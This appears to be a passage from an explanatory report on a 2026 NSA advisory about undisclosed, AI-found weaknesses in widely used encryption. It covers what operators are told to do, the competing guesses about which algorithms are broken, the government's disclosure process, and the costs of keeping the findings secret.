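British officials went a little further that day, confirming an undisclosed discovery that affected encryption in use. They saw "no immediate threat", according to a report in The Register quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. They also said the discovery was separate from the lattice work, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed this two days later and added that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. That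 was the most useful fact in their statement, because operators learned from it that the recommended replacement was still sound.

| Party | What it is known to have learned |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own findings and methods |
| NSA | What the companies reported |
| CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director | Enough to sign the joint statement |
| NIST | Unclear |
| Cloudflare | "Something", at a briefing |
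| The other endorsing companies | Not public |
| UK cyber officials | That the discovery exists, and enough to judge its urgency |
| Academic cryptographers | Some reportedly know, but have promised secrecy |
| Most banks, hospitals and utilities | No details, as far as is known |

The agencies said they were increasing their contact with companies in finance, energy, health care and communications. They did not say whether those companies would learn which algorithms were weak.

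### What operators have to do

The NSA gave operators three steps: list where their systems use cryptography, assess the risk, and start replacing the most important parts. The list can take a long time to make because encryption is built into products that organisations buy from others. CISA (2023) and its partner agencies had already asked for such lists in August 2023, and organisations that made one can now start replacing the most important parts.

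The NSA gave priority to firmware, the basic software inside a device. A device often checks new firmware with a method fixed at the factory. If that method fails, an attacker could install false firmware, and the owner may have to replace the device. The NSA therefore wants buyers to demand post-quantum protection in new equipment.

It also calls for "cryptographic agility", which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines as the ability to replace algorithms while preserving security and keeping systems running. This is useful whatever the secret findings are, because it would also help if someone later improves the lattice attack.

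*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that, for systems that cannot switch yet, the guidance suggests using established methods with larger keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. The NSA also accepted a widely available hybrid method, which combines an old algorithm with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda notes that this contradicted the agency's earlier advice, and takes it as a sign of how much the agency wants people to hurry.

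The official deadlines are much later. A June executive order gave federal agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, until 2031 to protect signatures in those systems, and until 2035 to finish. Soghoian reports that NIST has said it will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old methods.

### Guesses about what is broken

Nobody with confirmed knowledge has named the affected algorithms, so everything outsiders have written about them is a guess.

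The most detailed guess is in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026). The NSA told operators to check for several methods, including all but two elliptic curves. Those curves include the common 256-bit ones, such as P-256, that secure much of the internet. RSA was not on the list. Valsorda concludes that the 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also thinks the attack works on ordinary computers, because a purely quantum attack would pose no new danger without a breakthrough in building quantum computers, and the NSA mentioned none.

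A more ordinary explanation for the list is that the NSA was repeating its standing rules. Matishak and Martin point out that the agency had not approved any of these methods for national security systems in the first place, and that the guidance does not say anyone has broken them. Valsorda's reading fits the unusual hurry better, but we can't tell from the wording alone which explanation is right.

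According to Soghoian, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call an algorithm broken once someone finds an attack much faster than they had thought possible, even if nobody could run it in practice. The table shows how much this distinction matters, assuming an attacker with a million machines, each doing a trillion steps a second.

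| Steps the attack needs | Time to break one key |
|---|---|
| 2^128, the usual estimate for a 256-bit curve | About 11 trillion years |
| 2^100 | About 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | About two weeks |

A cryptographer could call the curve broken in either of the last two cases, but only the last would worry a bank. Outsiders don't know whether the secret attack resembles either one. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

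The guesses also lead to different decisions. If Valsorda is right, a bank that can't yet use post-quantum signatures becomes safer by moving from P-256 to RSA. If Prince's first post was right and RSA is weak too, the same bank would spend months on a change that may not help.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government uses a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal a flaw or keep it for spying. The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017, when Rob Joyce, who had run the NSA's hacking unit, was the White House cybersecurity coordinator.

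Under the charter, an agency that learns of a new flaw the public doesn't know about submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. Other agencies then have five working days to say whether they have a stake in it. A board with members from agencies such as the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security and the CIA considers how many people rely on the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, whether users would install a fix, and what intelligence the government would gain by staying silent. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government aims to tell the product's maker within seven working days. If not, the board reviews the flaw again every year.

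This process only partly fits a flaw found by a company's model. It governs what the government does with its own knowledge and gives officials no power to stop a company from publishing. Anthropic and OpenAI were sources of information for the government, but they also had a choice about disclosure. Telling the maker doesn't help much when the flaw is in mathematics, because an elliptic curve can't be patched and thousands of companies have to replace it.

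The charter allows partial disclosure, in which the government gives advice on protection without revealing the flaw or tells allied governments about it in secret. The December warning looks a lot like this, though no official is known to have said whether the findings went through the process.

If they did, the question about rediscovery should have counted heavily. Keeping a flaw secret makes most sense when nobody else is likely to find it, but two companies found these weaknesses separately within months. A third developer, or a foreign government with a similar model, could plausibly find them too.

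The NSA is also in an awkward position, because a secret weakness in other countries' encryption is valuable to its codebreakers. Under the charter, flaws in any encryption the NSA has approved go to the NSA first. Soghoian argues that the process does not weigh secrecy and safety evenly. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

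### What secrecy achieves

Secrecy is most useful when repairs are slow. A careful organisation could patch Copy Fail in days, but replacing encryption can take years and sometimes requires new hardware. If the companies published a practical attack now, they would expose everyone who had not yet switched, along with any traffic that spies had already recorded. An attack is also easier to copy than a model, because a mathematical method may fit in a short paper.

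Secrecy worked fairly well in one earlier case. In the 1970s, IBM and the NSA knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers. They designed the US Data Encryption Standard to resist it and kept the method secret until academics rediscovered and published it around 1990. But they were able to fix the standard before people used it, while the 2026 weaknesses are in encryption that is already in wide use.

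Even naming the weak algorithm could help attackers, because a problem is easier to solve once you know that it has a solution. This is a serious argument, but if Valsorda is right, the NSA has already revealed part of the secret in its guidance. He published his interpretation the day the guidance came out. Foreign intelligence agencies employ people who can interpret it just as well, but small hospitals usually don't, so the NSA's silence would keep more from the hospitals than from the agencies.

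### What silence costs

The warning alarmed people who could do little about it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that Bitcoin, which relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, fell to a two-year low. Google and Mozilla brought forward their own upgrades.

Soghoian worries most about rushed upgrades. He compares the situation to the year 2000 problem, when organisations had to fix how their software stored dates, but says they would not have years to plan and test the changes this time. A hurried change can stop important systems, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024. Banks have particular reason to be careful, since two banks that don't support the same encryption may be unable to exchange payments.

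Joyce, who has since left government, wrote that people were reading too much into the advisories and that the move is a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency, according to Soghoian. This matches the agencies' joint statement, though it isn't clear whether Joyce has any inside knowledge.

The actions of the companies that found the weaknesses are better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. They know the details, and the change costs them money. Their schedule suggests that the problem is less urgent than a flaw under attack, which needs a patch within days, but much more urgent than the federal deadlines of 2030 and later imply. A bank can use this as a rough guide, but it still can't tell which systems to move first.

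The silence also adds to distrust, because the NSA has been the most useful source of technical information. Soghoian writes that much of the field regards the agency as a malicious actor. One reason is that documents leaked in 2013 suggested the NSA had planted a weakness in a random number generator that NIST had made a standard. NIST withdrew the generator the next year. Some engineers may therefore hesitate to follow NSA advice that is probably correct.

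### Limits on further research

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report of 6 December carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic paused its work in October and Google in November.

The NSA is also considering stricter measures, according to two unnamed people cited in the report. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA would see any significant findings first. The measures would also limit what customers can do with commercial models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A request seems to have been enough so far, as with OpenAI's delayed launch in June.

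Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports a strong role for the government. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide "who sees what when". Seeing the research first would let the government protect its own systems before others learned of an attack. But it would also give the country's main eavesdropping agency time to use the attack before its targets could prepare.

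Soghoian thinks the restrictions will fail because foreign companies can do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. The 90 days is a low estimate, though, since in July AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind.

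The pause also stops people from testing the replacement algorithms, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, while everyone is moving to them. This is a bad time to stop, because cryptographers trust an algorithm after many capable people have tried and failed to break it. Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar point in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. The rules would also cause trouble inside the companies, which employ many foreign experts. According to one source, some of these experts could lose access to their own work.

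### How much more the agencies could reveal

Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST speak for it publicly instead of the NSA. He also points out that encryption depends on volunteers and underfunded labs, who will have to do much of the work of replacing it.

Briefing more experts would make a leak more likely, but it would give operators advice from people they trust. The case for NIST is good but not overwhelming. NIST is responsible for the civilian standards and does no spying, but it approved the suspect random number generator, and its statement of 3 December was less informative than the NSA's. NIST would need to know the findings and have permission to discuss them.

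The agencies could also name the affected algorithms and estimate roughly what an attack would cost, while keeping the method secret. Operators would then know whether to replace P-256 before RSA, and whether criminals could afford the attack or only rich governments could. This would help attackers somewhat by telling them where to look. That tradeoff is reasonable if attackers can already guess the algorithms from the guidance, but not if their guesses are wrong and the weakness is in an algorithm nobody is examining.

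NIST will soon have to decide how much its new timetable for retiring algorithms should reveal. If it retires one algorithm years before the others, operators will know which to replace first, but attackers will also know which to target. Retiring them all at once would reveal less, but banks and hospitals would have to set their own priorities without knowing which of their systems are weakest.
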